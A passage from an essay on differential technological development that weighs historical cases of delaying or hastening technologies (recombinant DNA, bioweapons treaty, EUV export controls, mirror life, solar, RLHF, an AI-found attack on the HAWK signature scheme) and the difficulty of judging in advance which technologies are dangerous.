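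The moratorium lasted about seven months, and the guidelines delayed the riskiest experiments for longer. Scientists seem to have observed the moratorium almost everywhere. The best-known breach of the guidelines came in 1977, after the moratorium had ended, when researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified.

The order of discovery clearly changed in this case, because a safety technology came before some of the experiments that needed it. While the riskiest work waited, Roy Curtiss, a geneticist in Alabama, bred a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. NIH approved it in 1976 for experiments that needed extra protection. The wait did little harm, since scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978 and patients could buy it by late 1982.

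It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. Experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated, and NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. Berg and his colleagues also asked for only a short pause, in a young field with few laboratories and hardly any industry.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and at about the same time greatly expanded its own weapons program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially did civilian work. The program employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used genetic engineering to try to make pathogens resistant to antibiotics. Soviet weapons scientists were therefore taking up Berg's methods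 while civilian biologists were agreeing to be careful with them.

In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got a detailed account of the program only in 1989, when the director of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992. By then, this major violation had gone on for 17 years after the treaty took effect.

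The treaty explains little of American restraint either, since President Nixon had already given up offensive biological weapons in 1969. He did so partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and because cheap biological ones would mostly help weaker countries. The ban may still have discouraged other governments, and it kept this work out of open journals and ordinary careers. Nobody has a good estimate of how many programs would have existed without it. The case does show that a promise to stop work that looks just like permitted research gives little assurance if nobody can check that it is kept.

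### Lithography machines for China

Manufacturers make the most advanced chips with machines that print circuit patterns using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. It has been unable to supply them to China since 2019, according to Fortune (2024). The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) attributes this to American pressure on the Dutch government.

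Seven years later, China still has no commercial EUV machine. In October 2026, a Shanghai startup showed a prototype light source with an output of 15 watts, while ASML's machines use several hundred. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimated that the light source was three to five years from mass production, or 2029 to 2031. A working machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and control systems. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, so without the export controls China would probably have been using one by about 2020. The export controls have delayed China's use of EUV by at least six years, and probably by ten or more.

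That delay is long by historical standards, but it affected only one country. Chipmakers elsewhere kept going, so the controls changed who had the technology, not when it was discovered. Even within China, the controls affected chips less than the machines used to make them. By 2022, SMIC was making fairly advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment by printing each layer in several passes.

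The controls may also have hastened Chinese invention. While Chinese chipmakers could buy from ASML, they had little reason to pay for inferior machines made at home. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own version of the more advanced kind of DUV machine in July 2026. Some of this progress would have happened anyway, since the Chinese government wanted self-sufficiency in chips before 2019.

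The Dutch government still lets ASML sell many DUV machines to China, though it requires licenses for the better ones. American lawmakers want to close this gap with the MATCH Act. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) says that allies would have 150 days to match American controls, and if they didn't, the United States could restrict their companies itself. China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch government, a US ally, accepted the smaller loss of EUV sales, but it opposes this bill. In November 2026, its trade minister told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over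 proposed US curbs on ASML*, adds that the Dutch were considering countermeasures.

### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that attack bacteria, recognize their targets largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to stop it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them.

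This warning came unusually early. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the technology 10 to 30 years away. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had been trying to create mirror life but stopped. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they believe nobody is now working on mirror bacteria, and several American funders have said they won't pay for it.

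Governments have moved more slowly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders as a step toward stronger measures. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But the policy doesn't ban most design work done purely on computers, or privately funded research, which would take a new law to ban. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

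The same American policy covers many other kinds of pathogen research, and Huxiu reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Restraint does much more harm when officials apply it to too wide a range of research.

Scientists disagree about where to draw the line for mirror life. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China who makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He and others consider it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early work that could have medical benefits. Mirror-image drugs are attractive because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the tools for making them would also help someone build a mirror cell. In Bostrom's urn, the drugs and the cell are balls tied together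 by a string. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes the geneticist George Church, who thinks "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work.

The warning has clearly changed what scientists and funders are doing. It is too soon to know how much it has changed when a mirror bacterium might first be made, because nobody would have made one by 2026 even without the warning.

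### Technologies that societies declined to pursue

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the group summarizes three case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger. For each, he estimated the value at stake and asked who held back and why.

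- Geoengineering: reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of climate damage a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on it.
- Nuclear power: Italy banned it, and safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Some countries forgo tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives.
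- Human challenge trials: researchers could have tested Covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have brought the vaccines more than a month sooner. Nobody ran such a trial for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route.

AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists have particular influence early on. Climate researchers avoided geoengineering for years, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. Regulators also have lopsided incentives, since people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for rejecting something that would have gone well.

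When societies stop using a technology, they also slow its improvement, which affects the order of discovery. Until about 1970, the price of nuclear plants fell as companies built more of them. Then regulation and protest reduced construction, and engineers lost the chance to learn how to build plants more cheaply.

The main weakness of these cases, as AI Impacts itself notes, is that perhaps nobody was strongly tempted to pursue the technologies. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no company can sell. These cases are good evidence that people forgo technologies with large public benefits, but much weaker evidence that they forgo large private profits. Two of the delays also led to many deaths, so delaying a technology isn't necessarily good.

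### How governments hastened solar power

Solar power is the clearest case of hastening. According to Our World in Data, a solar module cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Few customers would have paid the early prices without a special reason. The American space program bought solar cells for satellites from 1958 because nothing else would run for years in orbit. Japan began subsidizing rooftop panels in 1994. In 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price of electricity. Chinese manufacturers then built huge factories, largely to supply subsidized buyers in Europe.

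Cheaper solar panels attract more buyers, so the fact that costs fell as sales grew doesn't prove that sales lowered costs. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) therefore broke down the cost of a module into physical factors, such as the amount of silicon and the efficiency of the cell, and asked what had changed each one. They attributed about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market.

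Translating this into years takes some guesswork. Suppose the total number of panels grew by 40% a year with public support and would have grown by 20% a year without it. Both rates are invented for illustration. Ten doublings, which cut the price by about 89%, would then take 21 years with support and 38 without. The true difference could be much smaller or larger, but a delay of a decade or more without subsidies is plausible.

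Only the governments that paid for this policy had to agree to it. When Spain cut its subsidies after 2008, manufacturers kept what they had already learned. That is a big advantage over secrecy, where one refusal in Paris ended the effort.

### What prices do to inventors

Solar power is only one example, and people choose it knowing that it succeeded. Economists have tested the idea more systematically by studying whether inventors work on different things when prices change.

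Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested whether the share of American patents in 11 energy technologies, including solar cells and heat pumps, followed energy prices between 1970 and 1994. Prices rose sharply in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s. Because a field may also slow down when it runs out of good ideas, Popp used citations between patents to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to later inventors. A 10% rise in energy prices eventually raised patenting by about 3.5%, with more than half of the effect coming within five years.

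Every American inventor in this study faced much the same prices, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the result. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) made a better comparison, using about 3,400 companies and individual inventors in the car industry, from 80 countries. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and companies depend on different markets, so in any year some faced a larger rise in fuel prices than others. Aghion and colleagues estimated each company's exposure from the countries where it had patented in the past.

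When a company faced 10% higher fuel prices, it filed about 10% more patents on clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. Companies also tended to keep working on the kind of technology they had worked on before. An early push can therefore have lasting effects, but an industry with decades of experience in the dangerous technology is harder to redirect.

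Patent counts don't measure when a technology will arrive, but they allow a rough estimate. Suppose a protective technology would take 20 years at the present rate of research. By Popp's estimate, doubling the price that drives this research would eventually produce 27% more patents (2^0.35). If progress sped up by the same amount from the start, the technology would take a little under 16 years, about four years less. That would be useful, since in the earlier example of a weapon and its defense, bringing the defense forward by five years raised the chance of survival from 74% to 82%.

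The studies by Popp and by Aghion and colleagues are the most reliable evidence that people can steer invention, because they cover all the patents in their fields, not only the famous ones. Both concern technologies that engineers already knew were possible, though. Higher fuel prices can lead people to work on better batteries, but it's less clear that money can bring forward an idea nobody has had yet.

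### HAWK and an attack that came before deployment

In a recent case, an AI system discovered an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A digital signature lets a computer check that a message comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was a candidate in a contest run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic published the attack, which roughly halves the effective length of HAWK's keys, in July 2026.

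Researchers had already proved that anyone who found a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one. Claude Mythos Preview, working as a team of agents, did. One agent dismissed the idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. Developing the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert in the field. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but restoring their security would mean doubling the size of the keys, which would remove much of the reason for using HAWK.

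Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June. The designers withdrew the scheme from the contest on July 29 (The Hacker News, 2026). No product had to change, because nobody had deployed HAWK.

The weakness was found before the scheme was deployed, which is the right order, but AI probably deserves little of the credit. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week, though that person may have benefited from knowing that an attack existed, so AI could have brought the discovery forward by more than a few days. But standardizing and deploying a scheme takes years, and human experts might well have found the flaw in that time. The contest did more to secure the right order, because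 NIST publishes candidates and invites people to break them before anyone relies on them. In 2022, researchers using an ordinary computer broke SIKE, another candidate, in about an hour.

The same ability could produce the opposite order for ciphers already in use, because a model might find a practical attack on one before a replacement exists. Anthropic notes that many deployed ciphers have had less scrutiny than they deserve and may have weaknesses that models will soon find.

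### What separates the successes from the failures

Delaying a technology is much easier when fewer people have to cooperate. Controls on EUV machines have worked because one company makes the machines and one government licenses their export. The recombinant DNA moratorium covered more laboratories, but many of them depended on the same funder. The 1939 attempt to keep fission research secret involved only a few laboratories, but it failed because any one of them could reveal the secret. Speeding up a technology takes fewer people, since one willing buyer can start without anyone's permission.

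Technologies are also easier to control when the work is hard to hide. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs constant servicing, and a nuclear plant is hard to build unnoticed. By contrast, a Soviet biological weapons laboratory looked like a vaccine institute, and its work went on for years.

Substitutes can make restrictions on a technology easier to maintain or easier to get around. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and biologists could do safer experiments while they waited to do the riskier ones. These substitutes provided the benefit without the danger that had prompted the restriction. But SMIC used older machines to make chips that were supposed to require EUV, and so produced what the export controls were meant to prevent.

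Private losses matter most. Nobody was making money from recombinant DNA in 1974 or from mirror bacteria in 2024. By contrast, ASML's sales to China are large, and the Dutch government is resisting further controls. AI Impacts' cases fit the same pattern, because the public lost a great deal while any one company or agency lost much less.

Belief in the danger may matter as much as any of these. Between April 1939 and June 1940, physicists came to think a bomb was possible and saw Germany winning the war. Over the same period, the number of nuclear laboratories in America hardly changed, and the commercial prospects of nuclear power didn't get worse.

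### How far AGI has these features

AGI has few of the features that made earlier technologies easier to steer. One exception is that only a handful of companies can train the most capable models. They all depend on chips made with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which gives governments an unusually strong point of control. This control will weaken if China builds its own EUV machines or if better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs.

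Big data centers are easy to see, but AI Impacts points out that it may be hard to tell whether one is training an AI system or updating a search engine. Research on algorithms is even easier to hide, and in this respect it resembles biological weapons more than nuclear power.

Existing models can partly substitute for more capable ones, because a society that stopped at today's level would keep their benefits. But it would give up whatever AGI could add, which no other technology offers. Companies would also lose far more than in any of the historical cases. AI Impacts expects them to capture more of the value of AI than they could with nuclear power or geoengineering. If the Netherlands opposes the MATCH Act over up to $9 billion of sales, governments that depend on AI for growth will probably resist a halt much harder.

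AI Impacts also argues that regulation as successful as nuclear regulation, which slowed construction in some countries while others carried on, might achieve very little for AI. Two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that prevents most plants prevents most of the danger, but a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world.

The record therefore gives some support to the idea that limiting the supply of chips could delay AGI by a few years. It gives almost none to the idea that an agreement among scientists, like the one biologists made in 1974, could stop AGI, because so many people now have careers and money invested in AI. It is more encouraging about speeding up protective work, which public money can fund where there is no market.

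### Are the cases hand-picked?

People who write about technological restraint return to the same few stories, often because the stories suit their argument. AI Impacts deliberately collects technologies that somebody declined to pursue. The governance researcher Matthijs Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need checking. Even if all 160 were real, they wouldn't show how often restraint works, because nobody has counted the failures. The success rate would be 50% if people had tried 320 times and 1% if they had tried 16,000 times.

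The lists may also miss successes. If a scientist had a dangerous idea, told nobody and dropped it, historians would have no record of it. And some apparent successes may be technologies that nobody wanted very much. To deal with this, a researcher would have to choose a set of technologies by a neutral rule, such as everything listed as dangerous in a government report from a given year, and find out what happened to each one.

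Hand-picking cases seriously weakens any claim about how often delay succeeds. It matters less for claims about what is possible, because one good case is enough to refute the view that nobody can ever change the date of a discovery. It also matters less for claims about hastening, because the patent studies didn't start from a list of successes.

| Case | Effect on timing | Who didn't cooperate | How well the counterfactual is known |
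|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Less than a month's delay | Joliot's team in Paris | Well: the effort collapsed |
| Fission papers, 1940 onward | Key results stayed secret for years; effect on the German project uncertain | Two Berkeley physicists, unwittingly | Poorly |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | About seven months, longer for the riskiest work | Hardly anyone; one known breach of the later rules in 1977 | Fairly well |
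| Biological Weapons Convention | Unknown | The Soviet Union, for 17 years after the treaty took effect | Poorly |
| EUV machines for China, from 2019 | At least six years, probably ten or more, for one country | SMIC worked around the controls with older machines | Fairly well for machines, less well for chips |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | None measurable yet | Nobody known | Too early to tell |
| Geoengineering, nuclear power, challenge trials | From over a month to decades | Countries such as France, which kept building nuclear plants | Moderately; private temptation unclear |
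| Solar power | Plausibly a decade or more sooner | Not applicable: no agreement needed | Moderately |
| Energy and car patents | 10% higher prices bring about 3.5% more energy patents or 10% more clean-car patents | Not applicable | Best of all, but for patents and not dates |
| Attack on HAWK, 2026 | Days to perhaps years sooner | Nobody | Moderately: earlier attacks had come close |

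## Can dangerous technologies be recognised in advance?

In 1928, chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a new kind of refrigerant. Refrigerators at the time used ammonia and other gases that could poison a household if they leaked, whereas CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable. Under the scheme described earlier, CFCs were a substitute technology, one that gives the same benefit with less risk, so a supporter of differential technological development would have wanted to speed up their development. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

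The main objection to steering is that people would have to know whether a technology is dangerous before they discover it. Bostrom's urn allows for some foresight, because the balls have textures that give clues about their color. But CFCs seemed safe in 1928, and even careful people had no way of finding out otherwise at the time.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that technologies are hard to control both when they are new and once they are established. People can still change or drop a new technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote what he said happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". CFCs fit this pattern. General Motors could have abandoned them cheaply in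 1928, but by 1974 companies were making hundreds of thousands of tons a year, and governments took another 13 years to agree on limits.

Collingridge recommended limiting the damage from mistakes rather than trying to get better at prediction. He advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, keeping several technical options open, and preferring many small installations to a few huge ones. This is good advice for gray balls but little help with a black one, which by definition leaves nobody in a position to correct the mistake.

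Some technologies can be controlled, so the dilemma is false if taken literally to mean that none can. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a new technology often has familiar risks. Whatever a new factory makes, engineers can measure what it burns and releases, because even disruptive innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table". The article finds that societies have also done well at controlling risks that come from research itself and those of complex systems such as civil aviation, where engineers build precautions into the equipment and routines.

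They have done worse when the cause of harm is new, when the harm depends heavily on how people and governments react, or when the technology is a broad capability that nobody can define precisely. Superintelligence has all three features. Mirror bacteria have hardly any, since immunologists already understand why they might be dangerous and the risk would come from research. This may partly explain why biologists agreed about them so quickly.

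People's fear of a technology is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma. The Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterward, and the radiation may eventually kill about 4,000 more. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone, more than three times as many. These figures leave out the danger that civilian reactors help countries build bombs, but the preference for coal was badly wrong as a judgment about accidents and pollution.

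*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions in the dilemma, about timing, knowledge, and who has the power to act. The timing assumption looks doubtful for AI. Companies and their customers already depend on existing models, while nobody knows what the next ones will be able to do, so controlling the technology can become difficult before people understand it.

### Five technologies that people classify both ways

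Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives five examples of technologies that informed people put on opposite sides:

| Technology | Why it looks protective | Why it looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces that can survive an attack and strike back | They discourage other countries from attacking | They can devastate a country, and their owner might use them to strike first |
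| Missile shield | It can stop incoming missiles | A country that no longer fears retaliation may be readier to attack |
| Brain-computer interfaces | They might help people keep up with advanced AI | Companies or governments could use them to influence or dominate people |
| Vaccines | They prevent disease | An attacker could protect its own side and deny the vaccine to others |
| Geoengineering | It could limit climate change | It could disrupt the Indian monsoon and the harvests that depend on it |

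Nielsen has often heard people deny that these examples are ambiguous. Some tell him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, others that they are obviously offensive.

The missile shield is the clearest case of a danger that can't be recognised from the technology alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each have 1,000 warheads and that a surprise attack by either would destroy 90% of the other's. A shield that stops 95% of warheads would let 50 through if its owner suffered a full attack. If its owner attacked first, the other country would have only 100 warheads left to fire back, and 5 would get through. Because the shield protects its owner much better after a first strike, it could make war more likely even if nobody who built it wanted one. Examining the interceptors would never reveal this danger, because it depends on what weapons the other country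 has and what it fears.

The other examples are less troubling. Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall. He presents geoengineering as something that Bostrom called dangerous and others call protective, but Bostrom warned only against forms that would let one person alter the climate alone. A program run jointly by many governments is a different technology in that respect. For brain-computer interfaces, Nielsen thinks a lot depends on choices that engineers and companies haven't made yet, such as who owns the devices and how secure they are. A funder can support the safer version without classifying the whole field.

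### Who decides what counts as protective

Bostrom called work "neutral" for security if it helps attack and defense equally. Nielsen objects that such work still shifts power to people who understand and control technology from those who don't. Differential development usually assumes that the cure for a dangerous technology is another technology. Nielsen says that in this respect its supporters closely resemble people who want technology to advance with almost no restraint.

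This gives the classifiers a conflict of interest, though it doesn't make any particular classification wrong. A laboratory that wants to build something has an incentive to describe it as defensive, and it usually knows more about the subject than the officials who must judge the claim. Fisheries have a similar problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely take, political pressure pushes officials toward optimistic estimates. Nielsen recommends regular, independent evaluations from varied sources.

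He also thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans, which don't require a new technology. Like a lock on a house, a ban can be worth having even if it won't stop someone determined. But bans also shift power, in their case from researchers to the officials who enforce them.

### Bostrom's advice from 2002 to 2026

Bostrom named the strategy, so his own record is a fair test of how reliably a thoughtful person can apply it. *Existential Risks* ranks the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Bostrom still wanted superintelligence early, partly to shorten the dangerous period before there was a defense against nanoreplicators, and argued that its dangers were ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what".

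Nielsen replies that it isn't obvious that superintelligence would shorten that period. Suppose replicators would otherwise arrive in year 30 and the defense in year 50. If superintelligence makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, they arrive in years 3 and 5, and the gap shrinks from 20 years to 2. If replicators still arrive in year 3 but work on the defense goes only twice as fast, the defense arrives in year 25 and the gap grows to 22 years. To shrink the gap, superintelligence would have to make work on the defense more than about 2.2 times as fast. That is much less than the tenfold speedup for replicators, but nobody knew in 2002 whether superintelligence would help defenders that much.

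By 2014, Bostrom still wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, but he no longer wanted it soon, because he now thought its arrival was more dangerous than waiting for it. The claim that people must eventually face a danger supports delay as much as haste if they would be better prepared later. Neither technology existed in 2002 or 2014, so he changed his mind without seeing what either one did.

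Fashion may have had some influence on which technologies people worried about. Eric Drexler, who did most to make nanotechnology a public concern, recalls in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) that for years people could discuss advanced nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that this later reversed. Nielsen wonders how much people's idea of a protective technology depends on which danger they have been hearing about. Bostrom warned of a similar bias in 2002, writing that people probably overrate dangers that make good stories.

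In a 2023 interview, Bostrom said that it would be tragic if people never built AGI and that AGI could help prevent disasters from biology or nanotechnology. He also regretted concentrating so much on the risks. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview, describes only the regret as surprising. In 2002, Bostrom had wanted superintelligence early because it would protect humanity from other technologies. His 2026 paper, whose slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", also favours hurrying, but mainly because people now alive will otherwise die of ordinary causes.

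That standpoint wasn't new to Bostrom either. *Existential Risks* mentions that even a smooth transition to an advanced future that took 80 years would be a disaster for nearly everyone then living, but leaves open whether to judge it that way. In a note on the forum version of the 2026 paper, Bostrom says that the analysis from the standpoint of minimizing existential risk "might never get done". The paper therefore doesn't show whether he has changed his mind about the risk or only about which question to answer first.

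Between 2002 and 2014, Bostrom kept his opinion about the order in which the two technologies should arrive but changed his mind about how soon the first should come. This is somewhat encouraging for a strategy concerned with order. But a funder who had followed his 2002 advice would have spent 12 years speeding up the technology he then decided was the greater danger, and couldn't have undone that progress.

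### When safety research speeds up the danger

Work with the right aim can also bring the danger closer. The best-documented case in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, partly as an attempt to make AI pursue goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down. A person looks at two short clips of the system's behavior and chooses the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to get high scores from that model. With about 900 such choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

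OpenAI later applied the method, which came from safety research, to language models and made them more useful. In a 2022 paper, its researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method and released it that November. ChatGPT's success drew a great deal of money into AI and led rival companies to rush out their own products.

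Christiano defended the research in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers needed to get this simple method working before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. He thought it had sped up AI only slightly, because companies could have got much of the same usefulness by training models to imitate good answers, and somebody would have released a popular chatbot before long. He also argued that holding the method back would have hidden how capable the models already were, so the world would have found out later and more abruptly. Critics replied that even a modest speed-up in commercial AI used up time that safety researchers needed.

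Nielsen (2023) sided with the critics in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, arguing that some alignment work had plausibly sped up superintelligence and might have done harm overall. The experiments leave little doubt that RLHF made models more useful, but nobody has a good way of measuring how many months closer it brought AGI.

Safety work can be worthwhile even if it has some spillover. In the earlier example of an attack and a defense, bringing the defense forward by five years raised the chance of survival from 74% to 82%. If the same work also brings the attack forward by two and a half years, the chance is 78%, which is still an improvement. If it brings the attack forward by seven and a half years, the chance falls to 70%. Safety researchers therefore need to compare the two effects, because a project that helps safety a lot can still lower the chance of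 survival overall.

Nielsen also doubts that success in alignment would be enough protection. If one company learns to build a system that respects human values, its enemies can still build one that doesn't, perhaps a few years later and with far fewer resources. AI companies often say they have to build more capable systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen agrees that this is true of the technical problem, but he thinks building these systems makes the wider problem worse, because it leads to people who won't align them having more powerful systems too.

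### How investment can change a technology's color

Some technologies help attackers at one level of investment and defenders at another. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models suggested that growing investment by both sides may favor attackers first and defenders later, and the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws showed how. That example assumed that every user installs every fix. Suppose instead that only a share u of computers get the fixes. If each side independently finds a share p of the flaws, attackers can expect 100 × p × (1 − u × p) usable flaws on an average computer:

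| Share of flaws that each side finds | All computers get the fixes | 80% get them | 50% get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 | 50 |

When everyone installs the fixes, a tool that finds flaws is dangerous up to the middle row and protective after it. When 80% of computers get them, attackers do better in the last row than in the first, but not as well as in the middle. When half the computers or fewer get them, better tools always help attackers more. The same software could be dangerous or protective depending on how many computers get the fixes, so an expert who studied only the software couldn't tell which it was.

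This makes it harder to label a technology permanently, but it also shows what to find out. A government can measure how quickly hospitals and power companies update their computers, and pay them to do it faster before better tools arrive. In this example, the most useful protective work is routine administration, which is clearly beneficial.

### How accurate does the judgment have to be?

Supporters of steering reply that many cases are clear. Nielsen agrees that it is often fairly obvious whether an existing technology raises or lowers risk, and gives aircraft safety engineering and fire-resistant building materials as examples. Asbestos was a fire-resistant building material, however, which weakens the second example.

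Many of the clear cases also need little steering. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft because passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. Nielsen calls this a safety loop, and thinks it works badly when harm is slow or hard to measure, or when it falls on people other than the customer. A funder's help would be most valuable in those cases, but they are also the ones where it is hardest to tell whether a technology is dangerous.

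A funder can still steer usefully without being certain which technologies are dangerous. Suppose that speeding up a protective project gains one unit of safety and that speeding up a harmful one by mistake loses one unit. If the funder is right about a share q of the projects it chooses, the average result per project is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, which is positive when q is above 50%. At 60%, the expected gain from a hundred projects is 20 units. If each project costs the equivalent of 0.1 units, the funder needs to be right 55% of the time to break even.

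The funder can also leave the unclear projects alone. If it judges 40 clear projects with 90% accuracy and 60 unclear ones with 50% accuracy, it gains 32 units from the clear projects and nothing from the unclear ones.

A funder can judge most proposals correctly and still be wrong about half or more of those it accepts. Suppose that 30 of 100 proposals are protective and 70 are harmful, though all are described as protective, and that the funder judges each one correctly 70% of the time. It accepts 21 of the 30 protective proposals, but also 21 of the 70 harmful ones, so it does no net good. If half the proposals were protective, the same funder would be right about 70% of those it accepted. Improving the mix of proposals may therefore help as much as improving the funder's judgement.

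The required accuracy also rises with the harm that errors do. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a success does good, funders have to be right 75% of the time to break even, and if it does nine times as much, 90%. Being able to revise a classification lowers the required accuracy. If a mistake would do as much harm as a success does good, but funders notice it early enough to halve the damage, they break even by being right about one project in three. They can stop paying for a vaccine program that turns out to be part of a weapons program, but they can't withdraw a published method such as RLHF, so they should demand stronger evidence before supporting work whose results will spread on their own.

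Sandbrink and colleagues would use the classification only to suggest options, which officials would then examine more broadly. This limit is sensible because a second examination can catch some of the errors of the first. But the second examination also relies on advance assessment, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that formal technology assessment has rarely guided decisions about risk. It has usually shifted to easier questions or become a matter of procedure.

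### The record of long-range forecasts

There is little systematic evidence about technology forecasts, and most of it concerns when technologies arrive, not whether they do harm. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel score the list. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

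A score near 50% on such a list is much better than picking inventions at random would have achieved, because most inventions that somebody could describe in 1967 didn't exist by 2000. But Kahn and Wiener had called all 100 very likely, so they were badly overconfident outside computing.

*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that longer-range forecasts were less accurate, and that quantitative methods did better than expert opinion and other qualitative methods. Luke Muehlhauser looked for good evidence about forecasts of ten years or more in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), and found that most old forecasts were too vague to score or gave no probabilities. Few people have had precise predictions about technology checked over a long enough period to learn how well they forecast.

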